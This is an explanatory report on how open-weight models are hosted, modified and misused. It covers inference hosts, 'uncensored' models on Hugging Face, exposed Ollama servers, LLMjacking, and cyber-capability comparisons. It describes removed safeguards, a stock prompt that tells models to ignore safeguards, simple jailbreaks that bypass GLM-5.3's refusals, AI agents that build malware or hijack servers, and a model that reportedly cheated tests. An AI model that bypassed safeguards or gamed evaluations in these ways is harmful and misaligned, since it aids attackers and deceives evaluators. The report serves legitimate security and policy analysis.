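### One copy and a thousand users

One copy of a model can serve many users at once, because the chips can read the weights once and apply them to a whole batch of requests. Each additional user needs only more working memory and a share of the computation. Suppose one copy of GLM-5.3 on 16 H100s can serve 50 people at an acceptable speed. A thousand people would then need 20 copies, or 320 H100s, which would cost about $940 an hour. The real number of people per copy depends heavily on the length of their conversations.

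AI agents can share a copy of the weights in the same way. A group of agents like those in Sutskever's warning could run a thousand instances of themselves on a few hundred chips. If each instance needed its own copy, the group would need 16,000 H100s, which would cost over $1.1 million a day. Far more providers have a few hundred chips than have 16,000.

### Inference hosts

An inference host does this work for its customers. Featherless AI and SiliconFlow both list the 8-bit GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same prices Z.AI charges on its own API. Featherless AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) lists the far cheaper Flash model at 15 cents for input and 50 cents for output.

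For a single user, paying a host by the token costs much less than renting servers. Z.AI's service produces about 90 tokens a second, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A user who ran it nonstop for an hour would pay about $1.43 for 324,000 tokens of output, plus the charge for input. Renting two H100 servers for the same hour would cost $47.20. The user would need to run about 33 such conversations at once before renting became cheaper, or fewer if the inputs were long.

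This price difference helps oversight because it gives ordinary users a good reason to send their requests to a company that could read them. It protects less against someone who has something to hide and can pay a few hundred dollars to rent the hardware for a day.

A few companies both rent out machines and host models. Vultr, for example, rents out machines and sells access to both GLM-5.3 models, so how much it can see of a customer's activity depends on which service the customer buys.

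### Routers

Marketplaces such as OpenRouter that pass requests to hosts are also called routers. A router gives its customers one account and one interface for many models, so they can compare prices and keep working when one host has an outage.

The host may know only that a request came from the router, so it may have to ask the router to act against an abusive user. A router is a useful place for a check because banning someone there cuts them off from every host behind it. But a router can also make it easier to find a host that accepts a request another host refuses.

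Users don't always know whose model they are using. TechNode reported that before Z.AI released GLM-5.3-Flash, it offered the model anonymously as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. Ox Alpha became popular before Z.AI confirmed that it was the developer. Anonymous trials give a developer feedback that its reputation hasn't influenced. But users send their text to a developer they can't identify, so they can't look up its privacy policy or the country it operates from.

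### Logs, filters and "no restrictions"

Hosts that sell the same weights at the same price must compete on other things, such as speed, reliability or terms of service. Filters cost money to run and block some legitimate customers, who can easily move to a host without them. Competition therefore gives hosts little reason to add filters unless the law or their larger customers require them.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest cyber models to registered organisations, but Featherless AI advertises similar skills, describing GLM-5.3 as "excelling in vulnerability discovery and exploitation tasks". That wording closely follows the model card from the developer, Z.AI, so Featherless may have copied the description rather than chosen it to attract hackers.

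Some services advertise that they keep no logs. In 2025 OpenRouter told customers that it didn't store their prompts unless they opted in, though the host running the model might have a different policy. A host without logs still processes the text of each request, so it could run a filter on the text and then discard it. If the police report a ransomware attack three weeks later, though, the host may have an account name and a payment record but not the text of the customer's requests. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this service. Outsiders can rarely check whether a host really keeps no logs.

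"Uncensored" or "no restrictions" can mean that the host adds no filters to an ordinary model, which may still refuse harmful requests. It can also mean that the host runs a modified model that rarely refuses anything. Venice AI, for example, marketed its chat service in 2025 as both private and uncensored. Hugging Face's record for GLM-5.3 lists nine small web apps that use the model. One is described in its name as a free and "liberated" version, though that doesn't prove that the safeguards are gone.

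### Hugging Face and its modified models

Hosts and self-hosting users usually get the weights from a download site. The most important is Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. On 26 November 2026 it had 3,273,389 public model repositories, each a folder of files for one model (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The repository for GLM-5.3 recorded more than 400,000 downloads in a month. Many of these probably came from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly, so the number of people who downloaded the model is likely to be much lower.

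Uploaders can require users to accept conditions before downloading a model, but Z.AI did not do this for GLM-5.3. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The full GLM-5.3 has its own licence, though the Flash model is still under the MIT licence.

Anyone with an account can also upload a modified version of somebody else's model. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, on the news site Transformer). That is about 0.2% of the models on the site in November. The count is a rough guide to the problem because uploaders choose their own tags. It misses modified models without a tag and probably includes many small or outdated models and several copies of the same one.

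Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will do some of these things if a user asks, but its maker may not have designed it for that purpose. The policy therefore depends on intent, and the clearest evidence of intent is usually the uploader's description.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still had several other models on the site, described as "unrestricted" or as having had their safeguards removed. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which users could download only after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

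Uploaders could get round Hugging Face's policy against models with an openly stated criminal or offensive purpose by changing the description, and Hugging Face did not enforce the policy consistently. Stokel-Walker found that models other uploaders had advertised for offensive cyber work were still available. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. The claims come from people promoting their own models and may be exaggerated, but under a policy based on intent, the advertising matters even if the model works badly.

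Some of these models are also small. Stokel-Walker found one with 35 billion parameters, according to its name. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take about 18 GB of memory and fit on the gaming card described above.

### The case for leaving them up

People who make such models deny that they are building weapons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls them "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Weidmann has an obvious interest in that being true, and download counts can't confirm or refute it because they don't record how people use a model.

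The claim has some support from people with less at stake. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate software flaws. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the code used in the July attack, commercial models refused to help. Woodward still thinks free distribution creates obvious risks and calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

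Much of the disagreement is about how much a repository adds to what criminals could do anyway. Woodward concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to Hugging Face offering models with the safeguards already removed to everyone, including people who lack the skill or patience to do it. If most serious attackers have that skill, taking the models down mainly inconveniences researchers, but easy access matters more if AI is bringing in attackers who don't. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attackers, takes the second view and warns that near-frontier capability is now available to anyone, whatever their intentions.

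Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of these models outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a way to let users adapt a model to their needs without removing all of its safeguards. That might satisfy a security researcher whose work keeps triggering refusals, but it wouldn't satisfy users who object to any limits on principle.

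### Nvidia's purchase and the example of malware

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face connects the main supplier of AI chips with the main distributor of open weights. Nvidia benefits when people run models on their own hardware, since much of that hardware is Nvidia's, so it could be reluctant to restrict downloads. But it needs the US government's permission to export its chips, which may make it more sensitive to political pressure than Hugging Face was as an independent company.

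Nvidia already distributes models through its own catalogue. It offers Z.AI's smaller model, *GLM-5.3 Flash*, under the Nvidia Open Model Agreement, while Z.AI releases the same model under the MIT licence. Someone who dislikes one licence can download the weights from the other source.

Hugging Face can act quickly when an upload contains malware that attacks the person who downloads it. On 24 November the security company JFrog found a fake model, built by an AI agent, that stole passwords and other credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, though the account had returned under a new name within five hours of its first upload.

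Repository operators can handle malware more easily than modified models, because investigators can find the harmful program in the files and nobody defends its presence. A modified model's weights look much like the original's and contain no harmful program to find, so operators have to judge what people might do with the model.

Users looking for unrestricted models can end up with malware. Faisal reported that a researcher who scanned every public model on Hugging Face in late November found five with malicious content. In the largest campaign, two "uncensored" models came with a hidden program that gave an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Users downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and on 28 November a copy of one was still available through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

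## Self-hosted models and unsecured servers

Most people who run a model on their own machine want to keep their requests private. But thousands have made their models accessible over the public internet, many probably by accident, and anyone who finds one can use it for free.

### How a private model becomes public

Once Ollama has installed a model, other software, such as a code editor, can send prompts to the model through an API. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so it doesn't require a password.

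The problem arises when owners want to use the model from another device. If they change one setting from 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0, Ollama accepts requests over all of the machine's network connections. On a rented server, this usually lets anyone on the internet use the model, because Ollama still doesn't ask for a password.

Some owners may expose their models without knowing it. According to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), Ollama's example for Docker, a program that runs software in containers, makes the model reachable from other machines. Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an owner who has set the firewall to block outsiders may wrongly believe the server is closed. Cloud companies such as Hetzner and OVH publish tutorials and one-click templates for running models, but *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a survey from April 2026,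 found that most of this material lacks security advice.

A stranger who finds an open server can send it prompts, delete its models, fill its disk with new ones, or create a model with their own instructions. Tenable, a security company, rates the severity of this kind of open access at 10 out of 10, its highest score.

### The SentinelLABS and Censys study

*Silent Brothers* (January 2026) is the most detailed public study of these servers. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, carried it out with Censys, a company that scans the public internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries.

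About 23,000 servers, or 13% of the total, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Another 36% of servers appeared only once. Each observation is a sighting by the scanner, so the counts show that the core group stays online, not that anyone uses it heavily, although SentinelLABS describes the group as generating most of the activity. About 5,000 servers were online 87% of the time on average and had models running, which makes them the most useful to an intruder.

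The split between homes and clouds depends on how the servers are classified. By type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home broadband but presumably also many offices. In a broader grouping, telecoms and residential networks had 32% of the servers, as did hyperscalers. SentinelLABS considers both versions accurate. Nearly a third of the servers were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. Virginia, which has many data centres, had 18% of the US servers.

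The researchers could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. SentinelLABS therefore calls nearly one-fifth of the infrastructure anonymous, but the share is higher if "anonymous" means that an outsider can't name the owner. An outsider may know that a server is on a broadband network in Ohio without knowing whose it is. The broadband company could identify the customer but would normally need a legal reason to disclose the name.

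### Small models, with some exceptions

The most common models came from the Llama (Meta), Qwen2 (Alibaba) and Gemma 2 (Google) families. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most widespread, on 26% of servers, and smaller ones were nearly as common. Of all the model versions the scan found, 72% were compressed to 4 bits per parameter. At that precision, a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 7 GB and fits on an ordinary gaming card. The full GLM-5.3 has more than fifty times as many parameters.

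An earlier count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), measured the size of the running models. About 87% took up 10 GB or less, and only 0.35% took up more than 100 GB. So the large totals in these studies show how widely people have installed language models, not how many people have a frontier model. A stranger who takes over a typical server gains free computing and someone else's internet address, but the model is one they could have run on a decent laptop.

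That may be changing. In November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found that 79% of open Ollama servers listed at least one "cloud" model, according to Cornelißen. These models run on Ollama's computers, so they can be much larger than anything the server could hold. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger may be able to use the models at the owner's expense. Rapid7 sent no prompts and doesn't know how many owners had signed in.

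More than 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS study offered a model that can call tools, meaning it can use other software to run code, search files or contact a website. SentinelLABS rates this as the most serious risk it found, because a stranger might obtain internal documents just by asking the model about them. But the 48% includes servers whose models support tool calls but have no tools connected, so the number of servers where a stranger could do damage this way is probably lower.

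The researchers also found at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with a standard "uncensored" prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the scan could read only some prompts, and a model whose maker has already removed its safeguards doesn't need such a prompt.

### What a scan cannot show

A scan finds only servers that accept connections from the public internet. Ollama's default settings keep an installation private, so the study misses everyone who kept those settings, along with everyone who uses a different program. Private installations could easily outnumber exposed servers many times over, but nobody has a good way to count them.

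A scan also can't reveal who uses a server or what for. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* checked 254 European servers at different times of day and found 8% to 12% of them serving a model. The rest were idle but reachable. An active server could belong to a student with a side project or to a bank processing customer data, and the user could be the owner or an intruder. Censys sent two harmless prompts, including "What is your purpose?", to 10,600 servers and got replies from about 1,500. One reply was a Bible verse, and several others described a role in helping with mental health.

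Decoy servers, known as honeypots, show what people do when they find an unsecured server. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that Vectoral, a company that builds fraud-detection software, put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request came within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of the addresses were ever used to ask a model to write anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests were only checks of what was available, such as requests for a list of models. Some of those visitors may have been researchers running their own scans.

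### Why the totals differ

Counts of exposed servers since September 2025 range from about 1,100 to 300,000. The lowest is from Cisco Talos, a security research team, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the Talos search seven months later. The highest is an estimate by the security company Cyera, cited in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). Two other counts cover more than Ollama: a later one by Censys, described in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026), and one by Mysterium VPN, the subject of *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026).

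| Date | Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos | Ollama servers listed by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys | Ollama servers on one day | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| January 2026 (publication) | SentinelLABS and Censys | All Ollama servers seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| April 2026 | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Ollama servers listed by Shodan | Over 25,000 |
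| May 2026 | Cyera | Ollama servers (estimate) | About 300,000 |
| July 2026 | Censys | Servers exposing any AI-related software | 267,915 |
| September 2026 | Mysterium VPN | Exposed AI endpoints of several kinds | 36,769 |
| November 2026 | Rapid7 | Ollama servers in one scan | 7,675 |

Much of the difference arises because SentinelLABS added up every server that appeared over nearly ten months, including the 36% that appeared only once. Scanners usually recognise a machine by its internet address, and the addresses of home connections change, so the total may include the same computer several times.

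Decoys set up to trap attackers inflate the totals too. More than half of the servers in the 2025 Censys snapshot were on a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the machines there offered at least 49 services, while none at Hetzner offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were decoys and removed every machine with more than 45 services, which halved its total. SentinelLABS doesn't mention a similar step, so an unknown part of the 175,108 it counted may be other researchers' decoys.

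Counts also depend on the search method. Censys found over a quarter of Ollama servers on ports (numbered entry points on a machine) other than the program's standard one, where a simpler scan would have missed them. A scan can also overcount, because an open port doesn't prove that there is a model behind it. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counted a server only if there was evidence from both the software and the model. The 22-fold rise between the two Shodan searches is partly due to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama.

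The one-day counts suggest that between 8,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers are open at any moment. The core of 23,000 in the SentinelLABS study fits this range, but Cyera's 300,000 is hard to reconcile with it. The table is therefore not evidence that exposure grew enormously in early 2026 and then collapsed. Censys did measure a 63% rise in exposed AI software between October 2025 and July 2026, but the largest part of that total was n8n, a program for automating office tasks.

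### Does "governance inversion" hold?

Usually, one company runs an AI service and sets its rules. SentinelLABS argues that open-weight models reverse this arrangement, and calls the result a "governance inversion". Responsibility for the servers is spread across thousands of owners, many of whom would be hard for any authority to contact. Yet these owners depend on models from a few developers, so one company's decision about what to release soon affects machines worldwide.

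The study provides good evidence that a few model families dominate the servers it examined. All of those servers run Ollama, though, and Ollama's library usually offers a 4-bit version by default. That default is probably as responsible for the uniform format as any decision by Meta or Alibaba. A scan for vLLM, which companies tend to use on bigger machines, might find a different mix.

"Dependence" is also a strong word for the relationship, because someone who has downloaded Llama needs Meta only for the next version. The inversion therefore gives nobody a way to influence the servers that already exist.

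About a third of the unsecured servers were on hyperscalers' clouds, and many more were with smaller cloud companies. An open Ollama server accepts requests from anyone, so a cloud company could find it by scanning its own network, email the customer, and disconnect the server if the customer did nothing. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* puts the immediate responsibility on these companies because they advertise machines for running models without explaining the risks.

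The argument also overlooks Ollama itself, which is another central point. If the program required a password for outside connections, most new installations would be safe without any effort from their owners. Installations also share Ollama's flaws. SentinelLABS warned that a weakness in a common model format could affect much of the ecosystem at once, and in May 2026 Cyera disclosed one in the code that Ollama uses to load models. According to NewMaxx, it let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and other people's conversations. Ollama had released a fix in February, but owners who don't know that their server is public may not hurry to update it.

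The inversion applies fairly well to a computer in someone's spare room. But with rented servers, which may make up half of the total or more, a company still knows the customer and can switch off the machine.

### Hijacked servers

Strangers use these servers. In Rapid7's November scan, the model lists on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%) showed signs of outside interference. Some traces had remained since June. On 55 servers, intruders had apparently tried to reach password files and similar secrets. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that the scan did not establish whether any of these attempts succeeded.

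Rapid7 also found 1,190 servers listing models under names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus". Those models are closed, so the servers probably held small models that someone had renamed. A reseller might rename a model to cheat customers, or a user might do it to make the model work with software written for a commercial one.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, describes a case from June 2026 that fits the second explanation. Someone was using an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool that relied on a model to make the decisions at each stage of an attack. The tool sent requests for at least seven models by name, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Clark infers that its operator had replaced a paid service with a free one. Three of the four open-weight models requested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and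 the fourth was a 70-billion-parameter Llama without safeguards.

Sysdig observed one session of about eight and a half hours on 12 June and three more, totalling six and a half hours, on 14 June. The operator kept extending and rewriting the tool. All the targets were private systems used for practice, so the only known victim was the server's owner. Clark accepts that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, but using the server without permission was still illegal.

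Sysdig could describe the tool in detail because the tool sent its full instructions to the server with every request. Criminals who use a stranger's server reveal everything they send to whoever controls it, which may be a security company running a decoy. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that decoys caught three operators who were connecting hacking tools to open AI servers in spring 2026. An ordinary owner, by contrast, would probably notice only a busy machine and a higher electricity bill.

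By October, finding servers had become more automated. Symantec, another security company, found an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

### Stolen accounts and resale

Criminals also steal access to closed models. Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024 for attackers who used stolen cloud passwords to run paid models, and now uses it for both kinds of theft. It calculated in 2024 that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a bill can reach $100,000 within minutes.

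Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. Lenhard describes a "relay market" that sells American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts that sellers registered in bulk. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a campaign in which one group searched for exposed AI systems and others checked and sold the access. Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions from this campaign between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

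Reselling access to a major lab's models weakens the lab's controls but doesn't remove them. The filters still work, but the account is either stolen or registered under a fake identity, and it may carry requests from many buyers. If the lab bans the account, the reseller moves the buyers to another one, and the lab never learns who they were.

Criminals pay for stolen access to the major labs' models even though they could use thousands of open Ollama servers for free. Reliability may be part of the reason, but they probably also want abilities that a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't have. The largest open-weight models come much closer to the labs' models, but few of the exposed servers have enough memory to run them.

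## How close open-weight models are to the major labs' models

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly as capable as the best closed models had been four to eight months earlier. The gap was smaller on exam-style questions and larger on long tasks. Evaluators have concentrated on hacking, because a model that can find software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

### How evaluators measure the gap

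Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag in months. They compare an open-weight model's test score with those of earlier closed models and look for the first closed model that did at least as well:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to reach its score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this definition to an index that combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60. A short lag can therefore go with a large difference in ability if the newest closed model is much better than the ones before it.

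The lag also describes only the day of release. Until someone releases a better open-weight model, it grows by a month every month.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the same month, covering only cyber ability. At Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated the lag in general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, while Lee and Barry (2026) used a separate cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese rival of GLM. *How far behind are open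 models?* separates public tests from private ones.

| Source | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best models from January to May 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | Public tests | 4–6 |
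| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | Private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI didn't give the gaps in months, so the two GLM-5.2 figures are the times between its release date and theirs.

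The same gap in points on Epoch AI's index can correspond to different lengths of time. The four-month lag that Edwards and Emberson report corresponds to 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

### Why the lag depends on the test

Open-weight models lag the major labs' models by nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The questions in a public test circulate online, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

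Some public tests have also become too easy to show differences between the best models. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in percent. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to attack a system.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths contest (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
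| Repairs to public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models got nearly every maths question right, so that test couldn't have shown even a large difference between them. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April for selected partners only.

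CAISI combines such results using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, which allows comparisons between models tested on different tasks. On the resulting scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model with 400 more points would solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1).

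Any such average depends on which tests it includes. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, warns in his newsletter Interconnects that averages can hide a dramatic difference on a single test. He expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, because they can learn from plenty of public code and a computer can check whether a program works.

The evidence on coding is mixed. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, but GLM-5.2 was far behind on PortBench, another coding test. Outside coding, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for visual reasoning, which Epoch tested with photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

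### Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw or working out how an unfamiliar program operates. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty.

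The longer tests use simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", requires a model to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble carrying out a long plan.

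AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open-weight models had caught up somewhat. A separate study, summarised by 4o4-ai, ranked cyber tasks by how long they take human professionals. It found that GLM-5, a Z.AI model from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the major labs' models.

A few months make a large difference because closed models have improved so quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. At that pace, a lag of L months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as open-weight models can, or 1.8 times as long for a four-month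 lag and 2.8 times for seven months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the real difference in spring 2026 was probably larger.

Open-weight models partly make up for this by being cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who can make more than 40 attempts for the price of one may do well with a weaker model, although repetition doesn't help with a step the model can't do at all.

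Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next improvement. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested it together. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

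The gap was wider in exploit development. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 built none of this kind for the 41 flaws in the test, while the best closed models averaged 20.

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's test

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so the improvement came from further training rather than a bigger model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, although Z.AI described the new cyber abilities as "emergent", which usually means they appeared without anyone aiming for them.

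GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5. In its analysis *GLM-5.3*, the Italian company noze cautions against reading too much into such scores. When CyberGym's creators used models to look for new flaws, the models produced 759 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Independent tests also found a large improvement, though not parity with the newest closed models. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Lee and Barry put the model six to seven months behind closed models. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the closed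 models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's result suggests a shorter lag. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 try to build exploits without human help. It produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance, so on this test an open-weight model had roughly matched Anthropic's restricted model in less than five months. This finding is compatible with Epoch AI's because Anthropic counted one kind of success, while Epoch AI's index combines several cyber tests.

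The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios involving longer attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen closed models progress similarly, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

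Such tests may overstate what a model can do against unfamiliar code. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot a planted change more easily than it could find a flaw in a company's private software. Closed models behaved the same way, so the comparison between open and closed models may still be fair.

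Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if unrestricted models are dangerous. The near tie on exploits is less flattering to Anthropic because it means a cheaper rival caught up quickly.

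CAISI, which does not sell models, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and its findings partly agree with Anthropic's. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks. But it refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when CAISI tried a published jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its 13 scenarios. The safeguards thus seem to depend heavily on wording, and an attacker who describes the work as ordinary security research may not trigger them.

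These figures understate how easy the model is to misuse. CAISI calls its results a lower bound, because anyone who runs the model themselves can remove the refusals altogether. The bypass rate is more relevant to someone who uses an inference host or doesn't know how to modify a model.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing it, saying it would use the time to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. At first, only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to traeai.

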